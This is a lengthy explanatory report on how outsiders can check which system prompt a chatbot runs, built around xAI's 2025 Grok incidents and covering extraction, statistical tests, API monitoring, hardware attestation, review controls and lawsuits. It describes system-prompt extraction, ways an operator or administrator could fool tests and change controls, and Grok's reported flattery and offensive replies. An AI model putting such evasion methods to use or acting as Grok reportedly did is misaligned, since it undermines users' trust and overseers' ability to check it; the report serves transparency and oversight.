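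A chatbot's account of its prompt is stronger evidence when the same wording appears in separate conversations. An inventedprompt will usually be worded differently each time, while a sentence copied from a real prompt should recur. If a chatbot that is making things up had a one-in-ten chance of producing a particular sentence in each conversation, the chance of it appearing in three separate conversations would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Asking again in the same conversation adds little, because the model can repeat its earlier answer.

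This calculation assumes that the sessions share nothing except the prompt, but in May 2025 Grok could find the same posts about its behavior in every session. Every session may also omit the same passage if the prompt includes an instruction to keep it secret. Repeated extraction is therefore fairly good evidence that a sentence is in the prompt, but poor evidence that a sentence is absent from it.

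People who collect extracted prompts repeat their extractions in independent sessions to guard against text the model has invented. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied the prompts of 88 products, taken from six public collections, and compared copies of the same product's prompt from different collections. The copies varied in date and completeness, so even two accurate ones may not match. Lin and colleagues judged that two instructions in Grok 4.2's prompt worked against users, and they found none in Grok 4's. As of May 2026, xAI had published no prompt for Grok 4.2, so outsiders could not check the extracted instructions against an official text.

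### Comparing answers

A statistical test avoids relying on the chatbot's description of itself. Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues proposed one in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025), meant for companies that suspect someone has copied their prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, set out the procedure, which would work like this for Grok:

1. Write a set of questions. Put each one *k* times to the live service and *k* times to the same model running with the published prompt.
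2. Use a separate language model to turn every answer into a vector, a long list of numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. Average the vectors in each group and calculate the cosine of the angle between the two averages. The closer the averages, the closer the cosine is to 1.
4. For each question, mix all 2*k* answers together, deal them at random into two new groups, and calculate the cosine again. Do this many times.
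5. Work out how often the random groups were at least as far apart as the real ones:

p-value = (shuffles with a cosine at or below the real one) / (all shuffles)

If the two prompts are the same, grouping the answers by prompt should look like grouping them at random. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles produce groups at least as far apart as the real ones, the tester concludes that the prompts differ. A higher percentage means only that there isn't enough evidence of a difference, so the test can't confirm that the prompts match.

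Kröger and Barkett used the method to look for ideological edits. They began with short invented prompts, some of which gave the model a religious faith or a belief in a conspiracy theory. Across three models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the test classified 95 to 100 percent of cases correctly. The conspiracy cases were meant to be hard, because the model was instructed not to mention its belief and the questions were about politics in general.

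They then took the Grok 4 prompt from xAI's repository and wrote a version with a conservative Christian worldview. The test flagged all 37 comparisons between the original and the altered prompt, and none of the 13 between identical prompts. This is encouraging, but all 37 detections were of the same unsubtle edit. The researchers also controlled the prompt on both sides, so they showed that answers can reveal a change to Grok's published prompt but did not test whether the live service was using it. They couldn't try the May 2025 edit because xAI never released it.

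Such tests are also very sensitive. According to Kröger and Barkett, Levin's team found that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable difference. In *AgentProv* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues gave five small models a system message consisting of one space and compared them with the same models without any system message. They used Model Equality Testing, which compares two sets of answers by their characters or tokens (words and word pieces), according to *DiFR* (2025). The test found a difference for three of the five models. A positive result might therefore mean that someone had added propaganda to the prompt or only changed its spacing.

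The main obstacle is making a fair comparison. A tester can supply the published prompt to xAI's models through its paid developer interface, but must also use the same model and settings as the live service. In November 2025, xAI was quietly giving some users a new model and others the old one. Wang and colleagues say their test can't be applied to a closed model without a trusted copy to compare it with.

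The reply bot is harder to check because its input includes notes on the thread and search results, which can change from one minute to the next. A tester who can't reproduce those notes can't tell whether differences in the answers come from the prompt or from that day's news. Posting questions that need no search, outside any existing thread, would reduce the problem but would miss an edit that takes effect only when Grok searches, as the February one did.

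### Comparing a service with its own past

A tester without a trusted copy can still record how a service behaves and watch for changes. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 paid endpoints (each endpoint is one model sold by one provider). They recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to possible first tokens of its reply. Because these probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, the researchers compared averages, and they found 37 suspected changes. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

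All the xAI models that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models, supplied these probabilities at the time. Many other endpoints do not. For those, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for short inputs for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the model's answer. The model sometimes answers with one and sometimes with the other, but a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that only one appears. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had replaced a Mistral model with a different one.

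Such monitoring would probably have missed Grok's 2025 incidents, which both teams cite as a reason for it. It covers developer interfaces, and the reply bot has its own prompt. In July 2025 xAI said that no other service using its models was affected. If so, a monitor on the developer interface would have detected no change, though it would have let outsiders test xAI's statement. The 2026 study also counted only changes that lasted at least four days, and the July instructions were gone after 16 hours. In the laboratory, both teams tested their methods on altered weights, so nobody has measured how well those methods detect an edited prompt.

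A simpler clue is the length of the input. Developers pay by the token, so providers report how many tokens each request contained. If the count is higher than the tester's own, the provider has added something. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 endpoints on OpenRouter this way. At 44 percent of them, the count didn't fit the model's official format, in some cases because of a hidden system prompt. An addition like the eleven lines in July would stand out in such a count, but replies on X don't come with one. Even where a count is available, it wouldn't reveal that a sentence had been replaced with another of the same number of tokens.

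### How many questions it takes

Suppose a hidden edit visibly alters a share *p* of a chatbot's answers. A tester who asks *n* unrelated questions will see at least one altered answer with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share of answers visibly altered | Questions needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

For small shares, the number needed is roughly 3/*p*.

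Nobody outside xAI knows what share of replies the May edit altered. If it was about half, five questions would have been enough to detect the edit, and the public was asking far more than that every minute. Users could also recognize a single altered answer, so they noticed within hours without any organized testing.

The formula doesn't apply to an edit that merely tilts the answers. Imagine that Grok casts doubt on official statistics in 5 percent of its answers and that an edit raises this to 10 percent. A single doubtful answer proves nothing, because Grok gave such answers before. The tester has to compare two rates, and a standard formula gives the number of answers needed from each period:

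*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 5 to 10 percent, *n* is roughly 430 before the edit and the same after it. If the rate rises only to 6 percent, the tester needs about 8,100 each time. Someone must also have collected the first batch before there was any reason for suspicion.

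A prompt change is much easier to detect with questions about the subject it affects. The February edit affected a tiny share of everything Grok wrote, but probably a large share of its answers about who spreads misinformation on X, so anyone who asked about that needed only a few tries to see the effect. A tester who doesn't know the subject has to cover many topics. With 200 topics and a 5 percent false alarm rate, about ten will look suspicious in every round even if nobody has changed the prompt. A stricter threshold can reduce the risk of any false alarm in a round to about 5 percent, but detecting the same rise from 5 to 10 percent then takes about 1,100 answers per topic, or 220,000 per round. A well-funded group could collect that many through a developer interface, but hardly by posting questions to @grok.

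No number of questions can prove that a hidden instruction doesn't exist. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020) makes this point about testing any system from the outside. For example, an operator could send an extra instruction only to users in one country, and a tester anywhere else would have no chance of finding it. An operator that recognized the tester's questions could also answer them using only the published prompt. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping some test questions private and replacing them regularly.

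### Proof from the operator

xAI could spare outsiders most of this work by attaching evidence to each reply. The possible methods differ mainly in whom the user still has to trust.

| Method | What it can prove | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed fingerprint of the prompt | The company stated that it used this text | The company and its software |
| Attestation by secure hardware | A particular program ran, with a particular prompt if the signature covers it | The chip maker or cloud company, and whoever audited the program |
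| Cryptographic proof of the computation | The reply is consistent with a prompt and model fixed in advance | The mathematics, and any outside data that went in |

A fingerprint here is a hash, like the ones Git calculates for commits. Anyone could hash the prompt on GitHub and compare the result with the fingerprint on a reply. *AEX* (2026) describes similar signed records for requests and responses. They work with existing interfaces but, by design, don't prove what ran. A signed receipt is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect" (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*), so a dishonest company can hash one text and load another.

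A fingerprint could, however, work rather well against a lone employee. If someone changed the live prompt but not the fingerprinting software, the fingerprint on every reply would change, and any reader could notice. xAI described an insider of roughly this kind in both February and May 2025.

To catch lines like those inserted in July, the software would have to take the fingerprint after every program has added its text to the prompt. It would also have to leave out users' messages and search results, or the fingerprint would differ for every reply.

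#### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read or alter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses one to show that a safety filter has run. The hardware hashes the program containing the filter when it loads. For each reply, the hardware signs a document containing that hash and a hash of the question and answer. The user checks the signature, hashes the public copy of the program and compares the result with the program hash in the document.

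The researchers tampered with the filter's code in 10 trials and with the reply or the signed document in 200 more, and the check caught every attempt. Running inside the sealed environment made responses 25 to 38 percent slower, and each signed document added a tenth of a second. That delay would be tolerable for most chatbots, but the team ran only the filter and the agent software in the sealed environment. The language model ran outside it.

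Their design would not have exposed a changed system prompt. The developer's agent, prompt included, enters as a secret after the hardware has taken its hash, so a valid document is compatible with any prompt at all. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) closes this gap with a signature that covers four things together:

signature over hash(system prompt, inputs, model, reply)

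With a scheme like this, xAI could tie the file on GitHub to an individual reply.

The user would still depend on the hardware's maker and on someone having read the program. A program could contain a line that fetches extra instructions from elsewhere, and the hardware would still confirm that this program had run. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* similarly argues that a software hash means little until someone connects it to something real, such as an audit. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, records the expected hashes in a public log and builds its software so that auditors can rebuild it and get identical files. *Is private inference real yet?* checked several providers in May 2026 and found that one was running development versions with a remote login for the operator, a flaw that no check on the user's side could fix.

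#### Cryptographic proof

Song's prototype removes the need to trust a chip maker. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its model, hidden prompts and rules for choosing words without revealing them. It then produces a mathematical proof that a given reply is consistent with the commitment. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor without learning the prompt. xAI would also have to show that the committed prompt is the one published on GitHub.

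Producing a proof takes a lot of computing time. One proof took about seven and a half minutes on a graphics processor for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Song also says the system doesn't guarantee that results from outside tools are true. If a separate program gave Grok slanted notes, as Colin Fraser suspected in May, the proof could still be valid.

#### What providers offer in 2026

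Several companies already use secure hardware for AI, mostly to protect users' privacy. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* page explains how business customers can confirm the exact code running in an encrypted deployment before they send any data. Tinfoil's *attestation architecture* page describes a similar check for its customers. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, runs a chatbot called Confer whose conversations only the user can read. *Meta Introduces Incognito Chat* (Mazi, 2026) describes a private chat mode that Meta launched on WhatsApp. Meta later brought its secure cloud processing to its AI glasses, according to *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

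These services are designed to keep the operator from reading what users write. The same hardware can also let users confirm which system prompt is in use, but only if the company includes the prompt in what the hardware signs and publishes the text for comparison. No company appears to do this for a major chatbot.

Anthropic has at least worked on the underlying technology. In June 2025, it and the security firm Pattern Labs published the *Confidential Inference Paper*, which describes a design in which secure hardware signs a document showing that the expected code is running. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an August 2026 blog post by the company noze, quotes Anthropic as calling the work "just a sketch". According to the post, a company can for now show an auditor its logs.

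## Would a review requirement have stopped the changes?

If xAI had enforced a review requirement, it would probably have stopped the May 2025 edit and might have stopped the February one. By itself, it would have done little about the leftover instructions in July. Review is meant to happen before new wording goes live, whereas outsiders' tests can reveal a changed prompt only after Grok has begun to receive it.

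### From a rule to a lock

A rule that people follow only out of habit won't stop someone who decides to ignore it. Enforcing the rule takes several controls. Suppose an engineer wants to add one sentence to the reply bot's prompt.

The approved prompt is kept on a protected branch, a line of versions in a repository that nobody can change directly. The engineer has to open a pull request, which the software won't merge until a colleague approves it. If the engineer alters the sentence afterwards, the approval lapses and the colleague has to review it again.

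This protects only a file. The live service must also reject any prompt that didn't come from the protected branch, for example by checking a signature that only the review system can produce.

A review requirement needs a faster route for emergencies. If Grok starts insulting people at 3 AM and the only colleague who could approve a fix is asleep, waiting for approval prolongs the harm. A sensible bypass takes effect immediately, notifies other people, records who used it and why, and leads to a review the next day. A separate program can also compare the live prompt with the approved one every few minutes and raise an alert if they differ. The alert doesn't prevent an unapproved edit, but it can reduce the time the edit stays live from hours to minutes.

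All of these controls are software, and somebody has administrator rights over them.

| Control | What it guards against | How an administrator could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Protected branch | Direct edits to the approved file | Switch the protection off, make the edit, switch it on again |
| Second person's approval | One employee acting alone | Approve the change from another account, or exempt themselves from the rule |
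| Service loads only approved versions | Text pasted into the live system | Disable the check, or add the text in a later program |
| Emergency route with a record | Secret use of the bypass | Invent an emergency, or delete the record |
| Alert on any difference | An edit that nobody notices | Silence the alert, or alter the copy it compares against |

The usual defense is to divide administrative rights between people. Whoever can switch off branch protection should not also control the alert that reports it, and the log should be on a system that neither administrator can edit. Changes to the protection rules should also need a second person's approval. An insider would then either need an accomplice or leave a record.

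Dividing rights is hard in a very small company. The engineer Devin Kim, who sued over his dismissal, says that xAI had about thirty employees when he joined in April 2024 and later grew to thousands (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX*, 2026). xAI may have kept loose habits from its early days even after it was large enough to divide rights more easily.

*Binary Authorization for Borg* (2019) describes controls of this kind that Google already used on Borg, the system that runs its programs in its data centers. Before a program starts, Google's software checks whether someone other than the author has reviewed the code and whether the program was built from that code. Google applies the same idea to configuration, the settings that a program reads, which are much like a system prompt. Engineers can override the check in an emergency, but the override leaves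 a record that others can examine. Google designed the controls mainly to stop a lone employee from getting at users' data. xAI described the same kind of insider in February and May, one person with access to a live system.

### February: would a second person have objected?

Babuschkin described the employee as trying to help. Such an employee would probably have followed an enforced review requirement, and a colleague would then have seen the sentence about Musk and Trump before it went into Grok's system prompt.

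A reviewer might not have rejected the sentence added in February. xAI had just added a line to stop Grok from answering questions about the death penalty, so a reviewer could have taken this sentence for a similar fix. The Decoder reported that reviewers missed the sentence before a larger update. If that is right, xAI already had reviewers in February and the sentence still got through.

A few simple additions would have made a review more likely to catch the change. xAI could have required staff to submit each prompt change separately, so that a reviewer was less likely to miss one line among many. It could also have sent any wording that named a politician or the company's owner to a particular reviewer, and a search for "Musk" would have caught this change.

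It isn't clear what review xAI had at the time. In the May statement, which TechCentral quotes, xAI referred to "our existing code review process for prompt changes" but didn't say whether that process existed in February. If xAI introduced it in response to the February edit, somebody got around it less than three months later.

### May: which control failed?

xAI's word for what happened to its review process in May was "circumvented". So there was a rule, and the enforcement failed. That could have happened in several ways:

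- The live service accepted any text, and the rule was only a custom. The repair is to make the service refuse unapproved prompts.
- Someone with administrator rights switched a control off. The repair is to divide those rights.
- Someone used an emergency route when there was no emergency. The repair is to notify other people whenever anyone uses it.

xAI has not said which of these it was, or whether it was something else. Its promise of "additional checks and measures" would fit any of them. The distinction matters because a company can easily strengthen the wrong part. Asking for two reviewers instead of one would have made no difference to a person who avoided review altogether.

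An alert would have been useful in all three cases. If the system that recorded the time of the edit had also compared the new text with the approved text and alerted an engineer, Grok might have stopped talking about South Africa before most Americans were awake. The alert would also have needed to cover the program that prepares Grok's notes, in case someone had made the edit there.

### July: a change that could pass review

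xAI did not call the July change unauthorized. By its account, a software update caused old instructions to reach the reply bot, so staff may have followed every rule. A reviewer normally reads the lines that an update alters. The eleven old instructions were apparently in xAI's code already, in which case they may not have appeared among those lines at all.

A reviewer might have read the prompt changes and still approved them. Most of the lines were harmless, and one of the three that xAI later blamed told Grok to reply "just like a human". Few reviewers would predict from that instruction that Grok would praise Hitler. xAI itself had to run experiments to identify the three lines, even though it already knew what Grok had done.

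Tests of behavior would have had a much better chance. Before releasing the update, xAI could have assembled the full text the model would receive, run it on a few thousand saved threads and compared the answers with the previous version's. Some of those threads would have to be ugly, because the fault appeared when Grok imitated the other people in a thread. A run of that size would probably expose even a fault that affects one answer in a thousand, and it would take a company that owns the model very little work. A person or another model would still have to recognize the bad answers.

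The pre-release checks xAI said it added after the incident were the right kind of fix. But in November, the reply bot began praising Musk extravagantly. If an update caused this, the new checks either didn't test for flattery or didn't block the update.

At least one person at xAI was already testing Grok for political bias when the July incident happened. Kim says he began the study in June 2025 with Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, after getting a research leader's support because the subject was sensitive. As Kim describes it, this was a research project rather than a test that an update had to pass.

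Kim also disputes xAI's explanation of July. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, write that the episode came from "clumsy and inappropriate instructions" meant to overcome a possible bias in Grok 4. If so, someone chose the wording, and a reviewer could have objected to it. But the complaint doesn't quote the instructions or say who wrote them, and xAI released Grok 4 only the day after the worst replies. Kim's lawyers may mean the lines xAI had published on GitHub, the leftover lines, or others. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and they are too vague on this point to outweigh xAI's more detailed account.

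### What xAI has disclosed about its checks

Sixteen members of Congress asked xAI about its promise in a letter to Musk dated July 21, 2025, which Senator Hickenlooper's office published as *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). They wrote, "What checks and measures did xAI enact?" They also asked what tests xAI ran before updating Grok, and requested answers by August 11.

In August, nine days after that deadline, xAI issued a risk management framework, a public document about how it handles dangers from its models. In its February *RMF Draft* (2025), xAI had promised an updated version within three months, but it took six. The August framework doesn't answer the question about prompt changes.

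The omission is odd because xAI's August framework lists system prompts among the company's safeguards (xAI, 2025). xAI uses them to tell Grok to refuse to help with serious crimes and not to deceive users. Anyone who can edit a prompt without approval can therefore remove a safety measure as easily as add a political opinion. xAI has since revised the framework at least twice, in December (xAI, 2025) and the following June (xAI, 2026).

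| Framework | Monitoring | Controls on staff | Approval of prompt changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | xAI watches public conversations with Grok on X and responds "rapidly" | "Risk owners" responsible for particular risks; a plan for anonymous reports by employees | Not mentioned |
| December 30, 2025 | Adds real-time alerts and monitoring of public comments on X | Risk owners carry out periodic audits; job-based limits on access | Not mentioned |
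| June 30, 2026 | Adds reports from employees, users and other companies | Insiders listed as a threat; regular reviews of access; no mention of risk owners' audits | Not mentioned |

The monitoring has become more specific with each version, and some of it resembles what xAI promised in May 2025. But none of the three documents mentions a team on duty around the clock, and none reports how often the monitoring has caught anything.

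The June 2026 framework contains the best hint that xAI has controls over changes. xAI says it based its security standards on NIST 800-171 Rev. 3, the US government's requirements for protecting sensitive information on contractors' systems. Those requirements include reviewing and approving changes to a system before making them. xAI also refers to SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. An auditor may therefore have looked at how xAI approves changes. But companies usually show the auditor's reports only to customers, and xAI doesn't say whether it treats an edit to a system prompt as a change that needs this review and approval.

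Nothing public shows that xAI carried out its promises of stricter review and a round-the-clock team, though it may have done so without publicizing it. Companies have good reason not to publish details of who can change their systems, since attackers could use them. xAI also wrote its risk management frameworks mainly about disasters. The August 2025 version focused on events that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which are far more serious than a slanted answer about South Africa.

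However, the events of July cast doubt on the monitoring promise. xAI said it did not notice the bad replies until the morning after the leftover instructions reached Grok. The members of Congress wrote that Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times within an hour. A program that counted repeated phrases could have alerted staff. If the promised team was already at work, it either missed the repetition or lacked the authority to switch off the bot promptly.

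xAI's record with the framework itself is also discouraging. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, an article for The Information, reported that xAI violated the August policy almost at once by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. The limits in that policy were not demanding. One of them allowed a model to lie in just under half of the cases in a test of honesty under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, called such thresholds "near-meaningless" and rejected the idea that a coding model was exempt from them. An update to the critique notes that xAI had apparently added instructions against misuse to a prompt in late August and published them later. So even for a safety fix that xAI had every reason to show off, the public copy followed the live one.

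Review also works only if reviewers are willing to object. Kim says that xAI dismissed him on September 15, 2025, shortly before he was due to present his findings on Grok's bias, and that most of the safety team left afterwards. The court papers contain only his account. If it is even roughly right, xAI had fewer people to review prompts at the end of 2025 than when it made its promise.

### When the owner wants the change

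Suppose Musk tells an engineer to make Grok take a certain position on a political question. The engineer opens a pull request, a colleague approves it, and the service loads the new version. Every control has worked, and the record contains both employees' names, but it won't contain Musk's unless xAI requires people to write down who asked for a change.

The colleague could refuse to approve the change, and some people would. But Musk could ask someone else, change the rule or dismiss the person who refused. An employee's objection is therefore useful only if the employee can raise it without risking their job.

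Review could still have some effect. A colleague might warn that the new wording will make Grok bring up South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, such as photographs of dogs, and an owner might drop an instruction that looks embarrassing in writing. But reviewers can also make a change work better, whatever its purpose. The colleague might narrow the wording so that it affected only answers about South Africa and nobody noticed.

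One can reasonably object to treating all this as a failure, because Musk is entitled to decide what kind of chatbot his company sells, much as a newspaper's owner may choose its editorial line. An instruction he openly approves is policy, not tampering. The July line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI published, was policy in this sense, and nobody should expect a junior engineer to veto it. An instruction that the owner approves but users never hear about is a harder problem. In *Whodunit? 'Unauthorized' change to Grok made it blather on about 'White genocide'* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier told The Register that a sudden change might come from the model itself or from "the corporate owners of the model deliberately altering their behavior", and that users can't trust it in either case.

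Kim's complaint gives some reason to doubt that Musk was the main danger. Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing and that the obstacle was Jimmy Ba, an xAI cofounder and Kim's supervisor, who called AI safety "useless". Kim says that Ba misrepresented a coding model in August 2025 to avoid testing required in the European Union, until Musk stepped in. He also says that Musk once asked Ba to name a single rubric used to evaluate xAI's models, and that Ba couldn't. But according to the complaint, Musk's stated goal was models that reject whatever he perceives as "woke", so he may have wanted both thorough testing and a political slant.

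If an executive below Musk orders a bad change, a reviewer's record of it is useful because Musk can read it and overrule the executive. When Musk gives the order, nobody inside the company can overrule him, not even the board. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its 2026 stock offering, describes SpaceX as a "controlled company" whose directors Musk has enough votes to elect. In that case, the reviewer's record would matter only if someone outside the company could see it.

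## Who can hold a company to the prompts it publishes?

Nobody required xAI to publish its prompts in May 2025 or to keep updating the repository, which went quiet after November. Outsiders can still put some pressure on the company. Rivals can set a better example, researchers can score companies, customers can write terms into contracts, and courts and regulators can demand answers. Most of this pressure rewards a company for disclosing something, but very little of it would reveal that a published prompt was incomplete or out of date.

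### What other developers publish

Anthropic has the longest public record. According to Willison, its archive of prompts for Claude's chat apps goes back to July 2024. The archive also shows when prompts changed between model releases. On November 19, 2025, for example, Anthropic added a line to the prompts of two existing models telling Claude that it doesn't have to apologize to people who are needlessly rude to it.

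Some published prompts cover politically awkward subjects. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two Claude models to comply with US export controls. In the prompt for a later model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic instructs the model to confirm the suspension, treat the controls "like any other current political topic" and link to Anthropic's statement. The sentence that xAI disowned in February 2025 also gave instructions on a subject in which the company had an interest. Anyone can read Anthropic's wording and debate whether it is neutral.

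Anthropic publishes its prompts on a web page, without commits or hashes. In April 2026, Willison wanted to see what had changed between two models' prompts, so he had a coding agent split the page into files and give them invented commit dates, which let GitHub display the differences. Converting the archive this way makes it easier to read but doesn't protect it from being altered any more than before.

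The archive also seems to leave out most instructions about tools, judging by the leaked prompts that Patsakis and colleagues examined. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, is closed source, and Willison read its prompt in October 2025 by intercepting it.

OpenAI does roughly the opposite, publishing the instructions for Codex, its programming tool, but not ChatGPT's prompts. The Codex instructions include an order to GPT-5.5 never to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. Willison found in July 2025 that OpenAI mostly no longer tried to stop people from extracting ChatGPT's prompts. When he asked ChatGPT's study mode for its instructions in several ways, he got the same text each time. This tolerance is helpful, but OpenAI could end it without breaking a promise.

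Even a developer who pays for direct access to OpenAI's models may not see the whole prompt. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through the developer interface, with no instructions of his own, and it answered correctly. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the date in French. Some hidden prompt must have supplied the date both times. Willison wrote that he would be more comfortable with it if he knew exactly what was in it.

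Google's Gemini CLI, a programming tool, is open source too, and so is Mistral's Vibe, which keeps its main prompts in separate text files. Companies give up little by publishing these prompts, because the tools run on customers' computers, where a determined user can inspect what the tools send. A chat assistant's prompt stays on the company's servers, so outsiders see only what the company releases or what they can extract.

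| Developer | Prompts it publishes | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's chat apps, since 2024 | Most instructions about tools; Claude Code |
| OpenAI | Codex | ChatGPT; text added to requests through the developer interface |
| Google | Gemini CLI | The Gemini chat app |
| xAI | Chat assistant, reply bot and some other features, until about November 2025; Grok Build | Characters; the reply bot's earlier steps; newer models |

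Competition puts little pressure on xAI to keep publishing its chat prompts, because only one large rival regularly publishes its own. A company that stopped would be doing what most others already do.

### What a transparency score measures

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the center's *xAI Transparency Report* gave the company one point across the first 26 indicators, which cover training data and computing power. xAI earned that point by disclosing that it trained its model on its own computer cluster.

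The assessors were fairly strict. They gave xAI zero on the use of customers' data in training, even though they quoted a long passage of its privacy policy, because the passage didn't directly answer the question. None of the 26 indicators concerns system prompts, so the score doesn't assess grok-prompts. But xAI was more open than most of its rivals about its system prompts, while it disclosed almost nothing about its training data. If The Decoder was right to suspect that retraining was behind Grok's softer answers in April 2025, the relevant disclosure would have been about training data.

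The index rewards disclosure without checking whether it is true. A developer can earn the point on data workers' pay and protection by disclosing that it doesn't know what they are. This is a sensible way to encourage candor, but for prompts it would give a company credit for publishing a file even if its chatbot wasn't using it. Scores also go out of date, as the Future of Life Institute's praise for xAI's regular releases soon did.

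### Selling to the government

The US government buys AI models, including Grok, and is a large enough customer to insist on terms. On July 23, 2025, about two weeks after Grok praised Hitler, President Trump signed an executive order about bias in the models that agencies buy. The order's examples of bias, none of which resembles Grok's replies, include a model that changed the race of historical figures in pictures and another that refused to celebrate white people's achievements.

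The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) requires agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the neutrality rule, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A vendor may therefore sell a slanted model if it is open about the slant. Vendors must be allowed to show this openness by disclosing the "system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation".

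Because the items in that list are joined by "or", a vendor can keep its prompt private and hand over something else. The order also doesn't require a vendor that discloses its prompt to update it or to prove that the model receives it.

If someone had made the May 2025 edit to a model that an agency was using under such a contract, the hidden instruction to give "a specific response on a political topic" would seem to be exactly what the order forbids. The vendor could answer that a rogue employee made the edit and that the company did not intend it. If the agency ended the contract anyway, the vendor would have to pay the costs of removing the model, but only after "a reasonable period to cure" the fault. The real edit lasted hours, so it would probably have ended before the agency first wrote to the vendor.

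Outsiders can't use the order to intervene, because it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. It also applies only to what agencies buy, so it doesn't cover the @grok account that the public reads.

The Office of Management and Budget then issued detailed guidance on December 11, 2025, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, which advised contractors to read the new contract clauses carefully. The memo lapses on December 11, 2027 unless the office's director intervenes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

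Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism bears on accuracy, because an agency that relies on a vendor's own evaluation has no independent reason to believe that the disclosed prompt is the one in use. An agency that wants notice of every prompt change, or access to the vendor's logs, would be wise to write that explicitly into its contract.

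### Published prompts as evidence in court

Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, is suing xAI in London over sexualized images of her that Grok made at users' request in January 2026. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports that she brought the claim in June under data protection law and the rules on misuse of private information. In her detailed pleading in July, she argued that xAI is responsible for how it designed, trained and instructed Grok.

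The system prompt is central to her case. Her lawyers quote its statement that Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and its instruction to "assume good intent". But according to GDN Online, they also cite an instruction not to help users who are clearly trying to commit crimes.

News outlets disagree about whether the prompt lines quoted in the lawsuit were already public. GDN Online calls them "internal prompts", while a summary of another news story, AInauten's *Labour MP suing Elon Musk's xAI says chatbot added own fake abusive*, refers to "publicly posted instructions". Asato's lawyers seem to have quoted a file that xAI had published itself, since Ars Technica had found the words "assume good intent" in grok-prompts in January, six months before the pleading. No report suggests that xAI had by then been made to hand over a prompt.

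That makes the case more interesting as a test of publication, because xAI will have to respond to the quoted text unless the case settles. The requests for images of Asato began around January 11, while the repository's last known update dates from about November. xAI could accept that Grok was following the published rules, which would confirm that the file was accurate. It could reply that it had already changed the rules, which would mean admitting that the repository was out of date. It could also argue that the file applied to a different product from the one that made the images, in which case the public would learn something about which products the published prompts cover. xAI had filed no defense when JURIST reported on the case.

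If the case goes on, each side will normally have to disclose relevant documents under English procedure, including those that damage its own case. A party that signs a false disclosure statement risks punishment for contempt of court. Asato could therefore obtain documents that readers of GitHub cannot demand, and these could include the prompts that Grok received in January and a log of changes to them. But the documents go first to the other side, and the public may see only what comes up at a hearing.

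Asato is seeking damages and an order requiring xAI to delete the images and install "effective and permanent technical measures" against new ones. Neither would make xAI publish its prompts or keep the published ones current.

The case may even discourage companies from publishing their prompts. The plaintiff's lawyers could quote Grok's instructions because xAI had posted them, whereas someone suing a more secretive company would have to start from the chatbot's answers or a leaked prompt. A rule that made every developer disclose its prompts would remove this disadvantage for companies that publish, but the federal purchasing order does not require this.

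### California and the European Union

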